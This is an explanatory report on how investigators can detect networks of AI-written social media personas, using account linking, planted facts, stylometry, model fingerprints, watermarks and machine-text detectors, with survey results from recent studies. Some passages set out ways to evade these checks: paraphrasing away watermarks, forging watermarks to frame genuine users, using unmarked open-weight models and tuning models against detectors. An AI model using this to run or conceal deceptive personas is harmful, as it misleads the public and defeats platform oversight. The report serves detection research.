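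The paper's headline result is up to 68% recall at 90% precision. In the Hacker News experiment, recall was 68.3% with only 1,000 accounts to search and 55.2% with all 89,000.

Film discussions on Reddit were much harder to link. For 9,781 users, the researchers separated comments in the largest film community from comments in five smaller ones, and reduced both sets to film reviews. At 99% precision, the method found 2.8% of the matches. At 90% precision, the share rose with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places, from 3.1% for one film to 48.1% for ten or more. In another experiment, the researchers kept everything that Reddit users had revealed, split each history in two with a gap of a year, and linked about a third of the halves at 99% precision.

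### What carries over to invented people

A real person who posts under two names can be linked across them because they usually have the same job, home town and bad knee under both. Carol, a widow in Leeds, and Dev, a nurse in Ohio, were invented with different lives, so a model comparing them would find good evidence against a match.

Lermen and colleagues tested only real people. Their LinkedIn result is the least relevant to personas, because it depends on finding a real career, which Carol never had. The film result is probably a better guide, because those profiles had little in common except some opinions about the same subject. If leaked details work like shared films, one will rarely be enough to match two personas in a crowd, but ten might be. An unusual detail could help more than a popular film, though nobody has measured how much more.

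Failing to find the real Carol doesn't prove that an operator invented her. The researchers had AI agents search the web to identify 338 Hacker News users, all of whom had public LinkedIn profiles. The agents named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86.

False links are a bigger concern for personas than for the people in the study. Lermen and colleagues argue that their false positive rate should hold for ordinary profiles elsewhere. But an investigator of a persona network would be looking at accounts that support the same cause, and genuine supporters share sources, slogans and grievances. Most of those accounts may have no partner to find. The researchers' formula for precision is the one for a detector, with an added term for links to the wrong partner:

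precision = π × correct ÷ (π × correct + π × wrong + (1 − π) × spurious)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match. "Correct" is the share of those accounts that the method links to the right partner, and "wrong" is the share it links to the wrong one. "Spurious" is the share of accounts without a true match that the method links anyway.

Lermen and colleagues report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. That result requires no more than about one false link per million accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, too few to establish a rate that low. A single false link among them would have reduced precision to about 4% at that match rate. The researchers present the wider conclusion as a conjecture.

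### Planting a fact

Investigators can test for leaks by telling one persona something that nobody else knows, then watching for other personas to mention it. Suppose an investigator sends Carol a private message about an invented cousin who keeps bees on the roof of a closed cinema in Hull. If Dev mentions rooftop bees at a Hull cinema a month later, the information must have travelled from Carol's account to his.

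Laboratory studies of privacy plant private facts in one place and check whether they turn up elsewhere. *Topology Matters* (2025) gives private facts to a single agent and tracks how the facts spread to other agents under six arrangements of who can talk to whom. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) puts invented personal details in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and checks whether the details end up in another user's memory.

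The fact has to be hard to guess. If it has 1,000 equally likely versions and all 99 of the other personas happen to mention one of them, the chance that at least one matches by accident is

1 − 0.999^99 ≈ 9%

With a million versions, the chance of a match by luck is about 0.01%. But a language model doesn't pick details evenly, so one it favors, such as a lighthouse keeper named Elias, would be a terrible choice. To check for lucky matches, the investigator can borrow from Zhang's paired scenes by writing two equally plausible versions, telling Carol only one, and counting how often each appears in other accounts. Mentions of the version nobody received show roughly how often a match is luck.

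Even a clear hit shows only that the information got from Carol to Dev. Carol might be a real person who passed on a good story, which Dev heard from her or a friend of hers. The case for a single operator is much stronger if the two accounts have no visible contact and the detail was too dull to repeat. The test also means lying to someone who may be real, which is a reason to keep the planted fact harmless.

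A miss proves very little, because Dev's software may have retrieved the detail about the bees without the model mentioning it, just as So and colleagues' agents usually ignored other people's logins. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found private information in 68.8% of messages between agents but in only 27.2% of final outputs. An outsider who reads only the published posts would miss much of what passes between personas.

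### Separation against coordination

An operator can guard against leaks by keeping the personas completely apart, but then a persona like Dev can't answer the others' critics, back up their stories or turn up where they need support, because he knows nothing that they know.

*PiSAs* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in systems where agents act for several users. With private memory, 10.1% of cases violated the rules on who may see what. A hybrid design that added a shared store raised task completion from 58.9% to 65.5% and cut the average number of messages between agents from 12.7 to 6.1, but it also raised violations from 11.0% to 36.5%. Telling the agents to respect privacy did not eliminate leaks from the shared store. Leakage rose much more than task completion, though coordination might matter more in a persona network than in these systems.

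The risk grows faster than the number of personas, because any pair may provide a link. If each pair has the same small chance of an identifiable leak, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is:

| Chance of a leak per pair | 10 personas (45 pairs) | 100 personas (4,950 pairs) | 1,000 personas (499,500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.04% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 39% | practically certain |
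| 0.1% | 4% | 99% | practically certain |

Nobody knows the chance of a leak between any given pair of personas. Leaks, like contradictions, would probably come in bursts, for example when a shared store is faulty. They may be harder to notice than contradictions, because Carol's followers in Leeds don't read Dev's posts.

An operator can compromise by giving each persona a private memory and sending them all only a short common instruction. This removes most of the routes by which Carol's secrets could reach Dev. However, the two personas will still take up the same subject at about the same time, and investigators can link accounts by shared actions as well as shared knowledge.

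One leak links only two personas, so connecting a network of 100 takes at least 99 links. Investigators can chain these links, from Carol to Dev and from Dev to someone else, but a single false link would add a real person to the network, along with everyone already linked to them.

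## Distinct writing styles and stylometric fingerprinting

An investigator can link two personas through a leak only if one of them mentions something it shouldn't know, which may take months. Writing habits, however, show up in every post. If one person types for both accounts, the same pet phrases and missing commas may appear in both, and an investigator can count them. But if a language model writes the posts, a match may show only that both accounts use the same model, as millions of other people do.

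### How stylometry works

Stylometry relies on habits that writers barely notice. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are especially useful because they carry little meaning of their own, so people need them whatever the subject. Investigators also measure:

- character sequences, often runs of three to five characters, which pick up spellings, word endings and habits like "!!";
- punctuation, such as how often a writer uses semicolons or leaves out apostrophes;
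- syntax, such as sentence length and the order in which nouns, verbs and adjectives follow one another.

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed one of the best-known measures in 2002. Burrows's Delta is the mean absolute difference between two texts' standardised word frequencies. To standardise a frequency, the analyst compares it with a reference collection of other people's writing:

z = (frequency in this text − average frequency) ÷ standard deviation

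Delta = average of |z in text A − z in text B| over all the words counted

The standard deviation measures how much a word's frequency usually varies between texts. Dividing by it stops very common words such as "the" from outweighing rarer ones. The invented example below uses three words and adds a third account, Moira. Each cell gives the uses per 1,000 words, then the standardised score.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Carol | Dev | Moira |
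|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 (10) | 40, −1.0 | 55, +0.5 | 42, −0.8 |
| and | 28 (4) | 34, +1.5 | 26, −0.5 | 33, +1.25 |
| but | 5 (2) | 7, +1.0 | 4, −0.5 | 6, +0.5 |

Delta between Carol and Dev is (1.5 + 2.0 + 1.5) ÷ 3, or about 1.67. Delta between Carol and Moira is (0.2 + 0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.32, so Moira writes much more like Carol than Dev does. A real analysis would use a hundred words or more, because the frequencies of three words can easily match by chance.

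It would also need plenty of text. In a single post of 100 words, Carol will probably use "but" once or not at all, which gives a rate of 10 or 0 per 1,000 words and a score of +2.5 or −2.5. That one word can therefore change Delta by up to 1.67, as much as the distance between Carol and Dev. Over six months and 62,000 words, she would use "but" about 430 times, and her rate would stabilize. Investigators therefore have far more text to measure when a persona stays active for months.

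Newer methods don't need a list of words chosen in advance. Developers train a neural network on texts by known authors to turn each text into a list of numbers, called a style embedding. Training puts embeddings of texts by the same author close together and embeddings of texts by different authors far apart. Like Delta, the distance between two embeddings measures how much the texts differ in style.

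### Two kinds of question

Attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text, while verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Attribution is easier when the true author is certain to be among the candidates, who are then called a closed set. In an open set, the true author may be missing. An investigator who uses a closed-set method to compare Carol with fifty suspects will always get a name, even if her operator isn't one of them.

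Researchers applied these methods to sockpuppets well before language models could write convincing posts. In 2013, Thamar Solorio and co-authors tested them on Wikipedia editors suspected of using several accounts. In 2014, Sadia Afroz and co-authors used them to look for people with more than one account on underground forums. Both studies relied on people's tendency to keep their writing habits when they change names.

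Style is hard to separate from subject. Two people writing about library closures, for example, will share a lot of vocabulary. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*. They first use a language model to rewrite two texts in neutral language. They then give the model the first text and its neutral version as an example of a style, and measure how well it can predict the original second text from its neutral version. If the example helps more than examples by other writers do, the two texts probably share an author.

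Researchers tested a stylometric method on neighbouring paragraphs from Reddit and reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when precision and recall are both high. Their best version scored 0.84 when differences in subject could help it, and 0.69 on the hardest set, where the subjects were most alike. STAR, an existing style embedding, fell from 0.80 to 0.58. Personas that push one cause resemble the hardest set. Their shared subject can make unrelated supporters look alike, and once an investigator allows for that, less evidence remains.

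Accuracy also varies by language. In Miralles-González and colleagues' closed-set tests on fan fiction, their largest model identified the right author for about 80% of English texts but only 52% of Polish ones.

### Can one model write as many people?

The best-documented way to give a model a style is to show it somebody's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto et al., 2025) tested six models on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 ordinary authors. The samples averaged a few hundred words. In each test, a model received five samples by one author and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in that author's style. The summary fixed the content, so the comparison was mainly of style.

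The researchers then trained classifiers on the authors' real writing. One ranked the authors in each collection by how likely they were to have written a text. Another predicted whether the imitation and the original had the same author, and was right 88–91% of the time on real texts. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| | Real texts with the author in the top five | Imitations in the top five, with examples | Imitations in the top five, no examples | Accepted as the same author, with examples | Accepted as the same author, no examples |
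|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95% | 92% | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Emails | 80% | 60% | 29% | 96% | 86% |
| Forums | 90% | 36% | 19% | 66% | 53% |
| Blogs | 96% | 44% | 20% | 21% | 10% |

The high scores on news are weak evidence of imitation, because the "no examples" columns show that a model that had never seen a journalist's work still passed as that journalist 94% of the time. The classifier must have been responding mostly to subject and genre. Imitations of blog and forum writing, which is closer to what a persona writes, usually failed at least one of the two tests.

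Wang and colleagues varied the number of writing samples from two to ten, with little effect on the scores. When the samples were on the same subject as the new text, the share of forum imitations accepted as the same author's work fell from 68% to 53% across three models. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well be better at imitation.

But Carol doesn't have to match a real person's style, because her operator invented her and an investigator has no real Carol's blog to compare with hers. She needs to write consistently from month to month and differently from Dev. The experiment is somewhat encouraging for an operator, since the examples did shift the model's writing towards different authors. It didn't compare the imitations with one another, though, so it doesn't show whether a hundred of them would pass as a hundred people. The failures matter more if an operator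 takes over a real person's account, because an investigator can then compare the new posts with the owner's old ones.

In the draft manuscript *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested whether models can keep to the style of many kinds of text. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts, from memoirs to academic prose, to continue. They usually asked instruction-following models for at least 5,000 words in the same style. For English, they measured 67 grammatical and vocabulary features and grouped them into six dimensions, such as how chatty or informational a text is and how much it relies on the reader's knowledge of the situation rather than spelling everything out.

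People don't write uniformly either, so the benchmark compares each model's error with the ordinary variation inside human texts:

shift = average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the human texts' first and second parts

Most models shifted in the same directions. Their English was more informational, less conversational and less abstract than the original, and more explicit about what it referred to. In a persona network, Carol and Dev could therefore use different slang and spelling but still share a tendency towards tidy explanation. Real people vary in this too, so the tendency wouldn't identify either persona, but it is a reason to doubt that giving each persona a few quirks produces fully separate styles.

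The lean can be avoided. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, performed best. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. In Czech, the base versions of Llama and davinci-002 didn't produce usable text, and the best score, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as bad as the worst scores in English. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

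### Recognising the model

A model fingerprint is the set of writing habits that a language model shows whatever role it plays. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested how recognisable these habits are in political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 political statements five times, acting as advocates in a system that assesses political claims. Dietrich removed explicit signs of which model had written each analysis. Claude's analyses averaged about 2,400 characters, or roughly 400 words, for most kinds of statement.

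A small model trained as a classifier reached an F1 score of 0.978 on analyses of 24 statements that were not in its training data. Some habits were obvious even to a human reader. GPT-5.2 kept calling claims "not verifiable as stated", and Claude tended to comment on the rhetoric of insulting statements before answering them.

That score is very high, but the test was favourable. All the models received the same analytical instructions, so the experiment shows that different models doing the same job are easy to tell apart, not that one model playing both Carol and Dev would be recognisable in both roles. The classifier also had an "unknown" label, but its examples were texts by Qwen and Llama, so it was a weak test of how the classifier would label text from a model outside its examples.

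In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of tasks, giving 799 open-ended prompts to eight models from eight different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. About 95% of the responses were longer than 50 words. A classifier that combined several kinds of evidence identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was 80% using only word and character sequences, and 52% using only layout, punctuation and repetition.

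The fingerprint was also fairly durable. Accuracy was still 72% after another model paraphrased the whole response, and it fell to 56% when the researchers also removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation, and the opening and closing words. So layout and stock openings explain only part of the result.

How recognisable a model was depended heavily on what it had to write. When the researchers trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, the results for that fourth set were:

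| Task | Right model named |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95% |
| Creative writing | 88% |
| Explanation | 85% |
| Combining given sources | 39% |
| Rewriting a given text | 36% |

The pattern makes sense because a model has fewer choices to make when it rewrites someone else's text. The top row is the closest match for Carol's opinions on library funding, but the bottom row is a better guide if she mostly posts reworded versions of a press release. Each row covers only 40 prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

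Closely related models were much harder to separate. The combined method chose correctly between two versions of Llama 61–72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues also adapted two open-weight models to mathematics problems. Stronger adaptation made a model easier to tell from the original, but versions adapted to a similar degree often remained hard to tell apart. This could matter for an operator who trains a private version of a model, since hardly anyone else would share its fingerprint.

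Neither fingerprint study had one model play several different people, which is the case that matters most here. Milička and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's style under ChatGPT's long standard instructions grouped with the styles of later OpenAI models instead of with its own style under short instructions. A detailed persona description could blur a fingerprint in a similar way.

A fingerprint can also point to the wrong source. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers that were accurate on ordinary text could misidentify the model behind deliberately altered text.

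### How much text, and how many suspects

Stylometric fingerprinting is less accurate on short texts. When Modarres and colleagues cut their most heavily altered responses to 50 words, accuracy fell from about 50% to between 22% and 27%, and was highest when they kept the last 50 words. Many social media posts are shorter than 50 words. An investigator can get a longer sample by pooling an account's posts, as in the count of Carol's "but", provided that the same model wrote all of them.

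A classifier also needs enough known examples. Dietrich's classifier scored 0.866 after training on about 220 texts and 0.977 after about 440, with little improvement beyond that.

Identifying one person among many is harder than telling eight models apart. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent that measures 12 features of an article, such as average sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. It then uses GPT-4.1 to compare them with the same features of a known author's writing. Half the articles in each test were by the target authors and half by unrelated writers.

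The agent's F1 score was 0.827 with one target author and 500 of that author's articles for comparison. GPT-4.1 scored 0.681 when it had to judge style without the measurements, so counting words still helps. When the agent had to name the right author among three targets, its score fell to 0.595, and with ten targets it fell to 0.363.

The agent also did worse with fewer known articles. When it had ten per author instead of 500, it scored 0.674 with one target and 0.312 with three. Most of the benefit came from the first 300 or so articles. At 40 messages a week, Carol would publish more than 300 in two months, though they would be much shorter than the articles.

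Zhang and Zhang also tried the agent without naming any targets. It searched a database of authors for 20 candidates, then compared their writing with the article. The right author was among the 20 in 78.1% of cases, but the agent's first choice was right in only 7.8% of all cases and 12.5% of those where the right author was on the list. The main difficulty was therefore comparing styles. Lermen and colleagues matched people by the facts they disclosed, which worked far better on a much larger group, although those people had real careers to disclose.

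News is a difficult test because editors make journalists sound alike, and forum users may be easier to tell apart. Still, these results suggest that stylometry works better for checking a few suspicious accounts with long histories than for finding a network across a whole platform.

### The same model or the same operator

Suppose Carol belongs to a network of 100 personas on a platform with a million accounts, and that 100,000 of those accounts, including the whole network, write with the same model. A perfect fingerprint test for that model would find Carol's 99 fellow personas, along with 99,900 unrelated accounts. Some of those would belong to people who use the model to correct their grammar or to write in a second language.

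The table shows how the odds change as the investigator adds evidence, assuming that all the personas share each trait and that the traits are independent.

| What the investigator looks for | Other accounts that fit | Accounts run by Carol's operator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | 999,999 | 99 | 0.01% |
| The same model as Carol | 99,999 | 99 | 0.1% |
| Also a trait found in one unrelated account in 1,000 | about 199 | 99 | 50% |
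| Also a trait found in one unrelated account in 100 | about 100 | 99 | 99% |

A matching fingerprint makes it ten times as likely that two accounts share an operator, but 999 of every 1,000 accounts that match Carol's still have a different operator. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the one in this example already identifies the software without error, and the investigator needs to know who is running the account.

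Classifier errors add to the problem. At 81% accuracy, a fingerprint test would miss roughly a fifth of Carol's network and wrongly include users of other models. The classifiers Modarres and colleagues trained could only assign a post to one of the models in each test, even if a person had written it unaided. The researchers warn against using their method alone to make decisions about individuals.

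To show that personas written with the same model also have the same operator, an investigator needs to find something that honest users of the model would be unlikely to have in common. Some evidence may be in the writing. If the operator types the profile biographies by hand, the same odd misspelling might appear in several of them. The personas' posts may also repeat an unusual phrase from a common brief, or come from a privately adapted model that few outsiders could use. Other evidence doesn't depend on style, such as a fact that leaked from one persona to another, a shared device, or a model provider's record of one customer requesting posts for all of them.

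Different fingerprints don't clear Carol and Dev, either. Their operator could use two models, or write some of the posts by hand.

The hardest number to establish is how often unrelated accounts share a trait. A slogan that appears in one in 1,000 accounts across the whole platform might appear in half the accounts that post against a library closure, so investigators have to compare suspected accounts with genuine ones that post about the same subject.

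## Detecting machine-written text in single posts and whole accounts

A model fingerprint is useful only if a model wrote the post. Machine-text detectors try to establish whether one did, and there are four main kinds. Some measure how predictable the text is, some learn from labelled examples, some look for a hidden mark left by the model's provider, and some search the provider's records for the same text.

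Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall (here, the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags) against the false positive rate as the detector's threshold moves from strict to lenient. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so a detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

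### Predictable text

Language models favour likely words, so their text is usually easier for another model to predict than human writing is. A likelihood-based detector uses a language model to calculate how probable each word in a text is, given the words before it, and returns a score. It needs no training examples. But *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that this kind of detector performs best with access to the model that wrote the text. An investigator looking at Carol's posts usually won't know which model that was.

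Less predictable wording makes this kind of detector less accurate. Sadasivan and colleagues tested one, DetectGPT, on news passages of about 300 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.965 on the original machine text and 0.252 after other models paraphrased it. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the human passages as more machine-like than the paraphrased ones.

Human writing can also be predictable, especially when the writer has a limited vocabulary. A 2023 Stanford study found that detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as machine-written, according to New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026).

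### Trained classifiers

Developers can instead train a classifier on thousands of texts they know to be human- or machine-written. The classifier gives each new text a score, which sellers often present as the probability that a model wrote it. The score is accurate as a probability only if machine-written text is as common where people use the classifier as it was in the training set.

Classifiers can be excellent at detecting machine-written text that resembles their training data. In one of Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from its GPT-2 model caught every machine-written passage, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 60% after the passages were paraphrased. The researchers also note that developers have to retrain such classifiers for each new model to get reliable results.

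### Watermarks

The other two families depend on the company that runs the model. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the company's software adds to the text as the model writes. Stellman (2026) explains two methods in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. In one, the green-list method, the software uses a secret rule and the text so far to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens before each new token. It then makes the model more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the rule can count the green tokens and calculate how likely that many would be by chance.

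A watermark is much easier to detect in longer text. Suppose it favors "green" tokens, which make up half the vocabulary at each step. An unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A hypothetical watermark that raised the share to 65% would produce about 130, more than four standard deviations above that average. In a 30-token post, the same watermark would produce 19 or 20 green tokens, compared with an average of 15 in unmarked posts, and about one unmarked post in 20 contains 20 or more. Pooling 40 marked posts of this length would raise the excess to about ten standard deviations.

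Watermarks reduce the quality of writing only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code on marking AI content (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Carol's 60-word messages are well below that threshold. Anthropic warns that its watermark may be undetectable in text that is too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing, Axios reports in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

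Watermarks work very well on intact text of reasonable length. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a green-list scheme that caught 99.8% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1%. But in their own tests, repeated paraphrasing reduced recall from 99.3% to 9.7%, and human raters still scored most of the paraphrases highly for grammar and for keeping the meaning. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, has a similar weakness. New University reports that in the company's tests, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter.

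An attacker can also forge a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues inferred enough of one scheme's hidden pattern to write text that its detector flagged as machine-written, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013. Someone could use such a forgery to make a genuine opponent look like a bot.

Even when Anthropic's watermark is detected correctly, it can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat, Uuk reports, so it can't link Carol to Dev any better than a model fingerprint can. Most people who deal with Carol couldn't run the test anyway, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their detectors to approved organisations such as regulators and researchers. The restriction also makes it hard for outsiders to check the companies' error rates. Simon Cole, a criminologist who studies forensic science, told New University that this could be a problem for people who need to test the evidence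 against them.

### The legal duty to mark text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026). Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

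According to Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, the law also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, and fines can be as high as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, the marking has to be effective, robust and reliable only "where technically feasible" (Mondaq, *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Are Now Live*), which leaves a lot of leeway for text.

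Coverage is patchy even among companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code or announced a watermark. Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched since 2 August wherever it offers them, and has been adding older models in stages. OpenAI planned to switch textGrain on by default for people in the EU who use ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool. The mark is off by default worldwide for customers whose own software calls OpenAI's models, which is how a large persona network would probably run.

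Open-weight models are a bigger gap. The software that runs a model adds the watermark as it generates text, and someone who runs a downloaded model controls that software, so a legal duty on developers doesn't close this gap. Sadasivan and colleagues noted in 2023 that watermarking would have to cover all the major models to prevent misuse, because an operator could otherwise use a model that lacks it.

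Article 50 also covers people who use AI professionally. Hamit reports that they must label machine-written text on matters of public interest unless someone has substantively reviewed it. An operator paid to run Carol's library campaign could be breaking that rule, but someone willing to pass her off as a real retired teacher is unlikely to label her posts.

### A provider's stored outputs

A provider can detect its model's text without a watermark if it keeps a copy of everything the model writes. When someone submits a suspicious post, software searches the copies for text with a similar meaning. Krishna and co-authors proposed this in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing, which changes the words more than the meaning. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, it held up better than a watermark, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to below 60% after repeated paraphrasing.

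Storing every conversation also seriously reduces users' privacy. Each provider can search only its own records, so it would miss text from privately run open-weight models. Short posts are hard to trace because a search by meaning for "Save the Elm Road library" could match requests from many unconnected supporters.

False matches arise easily when people use models to edit. If a student asks a chatbot to reword an essay, the provider stores the reworded version, and a search will match the student's original to it. Sadasivan and colleagues found that a malicious accuser could produce such a false match every time.

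### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any possible detector can perform, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible properties of a text, in how often the two sources produce texts with that property. If 30% of a model's posts and 10% of people's posts contained a dash, TV would be at least 0.2. TV is 0 if both sources produce each text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

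"The detector flags this text" is itself a property, so a detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying that to every point on the curve gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine-written text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine-written ones. A detector can catch 90% at the same false positive rate only if the distance is at least 0.89.

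The bound is proven, but the proof doesn't establish how large TV is for real posts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. They acknowledge that it is extremely hard to measure for real text, and their evidence comes from artificial data and from GPT-2 models of different sizes, with text reduced to five categories of token. This is weak evidence for a forecast about current systems. Developers now train models to be helpful and polite as well as to predict text, which may make the models more capable and also less like the average person on Reddit. In the study by Milička and colleagues, the model closest to human English had no such training.

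Watermarks are a partial exception because they push machine text away from human text, so the total variation distance between the two can be high even if they read alike.

### Judging an account

The other reply to Sadasivan and colleagues is that an investigator rarely has to judge from one post. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the example of a suspected Twitter bot, which will usually have published plenty of text. The same bound applies, but TV now measures the difference between whole collections of posts. If the posts are independent and the two sources aren't identical, it approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows, however similar the single posts are. The number of posts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the difference for single posts, so if a new model halved that difference, an investigator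 would need about four times as many.

Take a detector whose scores follow a bell curve for both people and models, with the model's posts scoring 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. The two curves overlap almost completely, and TV is only about 0.12. If the investigator averages the scores of n posts, and any two posts from the same account have a correlation of ρ, then

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2), where d = 0.3 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

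Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table also shows how many machine-run accounts the detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones.

| Posts | AUROC, independent posts | Caught | AUROC, correlation of 0.05 | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2% | 0.58 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 8% | 0.71 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 75% | 0.81 | 14% |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | practically all | 0.83 | 16% |

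When posts are independent, Chakraborty and colleagues are clearly right that more posts improve detection, and a nearly useless detector becomes a good one after 100 posts. But a correlation of just 0.05 between posts removes most of the benefit, and AUROC levels off at about 0.83 however many posts are added.

The scores of one person's posts are correlated because people have writing habits. A retired civil servant who writes careful, formal prose may get a slightly high score on every post. Reading 1,000 of her posts shows more precisely how formally she writes, but not whether she uses a model. Comparing her with other formal writers instead of everyone on the platform could help, because less of the difference in scores would come from ordinary variation between people.

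Chakraborty and colleagues allow for dependence between posts, and their second theorem shows that it increases the number of posts needed for detection. But they assume that the text falls into groups, such as topics, that are independent of one another. If Carol moves from libraries to gardening, a persistent style would carry over, so her posts on the two topics would not be independent.

Their experiments support the general idea under easier conditions. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts instead of one. The texts were independent pairs of news or encyclopedia passages, not two posts from one account, and GPT-2, released in 2019, generated the machine versions.

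### Tests on short social media posts

Short replies are closer to what a persona writes. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on writing one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each model had to answer as a particular real user would, given a description based on that user's earlier replies. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies, so random guessing would be right half the time.

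The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Persona descriptions did little or nothing to help the models avoid detection, and sometimes made their replies easier to spot. Optimising the replies to look human lowered the classifier's accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

Emotion was a more reliable sign of machine-written text than formatting. The level of toxicity in the replies was among the most useful clues on all three platforms. Optimisation largely removed differences in hashtags and emojis on X, but differences in toxicity and emotional expression persisted. Optimisation also involved a trade-off, because the replies that looked most human were less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. This matters less to a persona's operator, who has no real reply to match but still has to keep the persona on topic.

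The results also suggest that better models won't automatically be harder to detect. Llama 3.1 70B, by far the largest model tested, was no more human-like than the smaller Llama models, and models trained to follow instructions were generally less human-like than versions without that training.

An accuracy of 75% is far too low for judging a single post. If the classifier erred equally often on human and machine-written replies, it would wrongly flag a quarter of the human ones. It is more promising for judging whole accounts. Under the bell-curve assumption, 75% accuracy corresponds to a separation of about 1.35 standard deviations, over four times that in the worked example. With 20 posts per account and the same correlation of 0.05, AUROC would be above 0.99.

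That estimate is optimistic because the classifier was trained on replies from the same model it was tested on. An investigator looking at Carol has no labelled posts from her operator's system, and the correlation between real posts may be higher than 0.05.

### Models tuned against detectors

Operators may also adapt a model to avoid detection. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tuned three open-weight models to get more human-looking scores from a particular detector and tested them using Reddit comments. The tests included two likelihood-based detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and a third that uses a style embedding to compare each comment with 100 examples from the untuned model. A control uses the same examples but compares meaning.

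| Detector | AUROC, original models | Tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | Tuned against the style-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Meaning-based control | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Style-based | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Tuning defeated both likelihood-based detectors, which already performed poorly on these comments. It barely affected the style-based detector, even when the tuning was aimed at it. The control shows that the examples alone don't explain the difference. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that "human" is too vague a target, because every person has a particular style and a model that learns only to look less like a machine doesn't acquire one.

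The style-based detector had an unusual advantage here because its examples came from the same base model as the text being tested. But it still worked with examples from different models in the researchers' other tests, so an investigator may not need to know exactly which model an operator uses.

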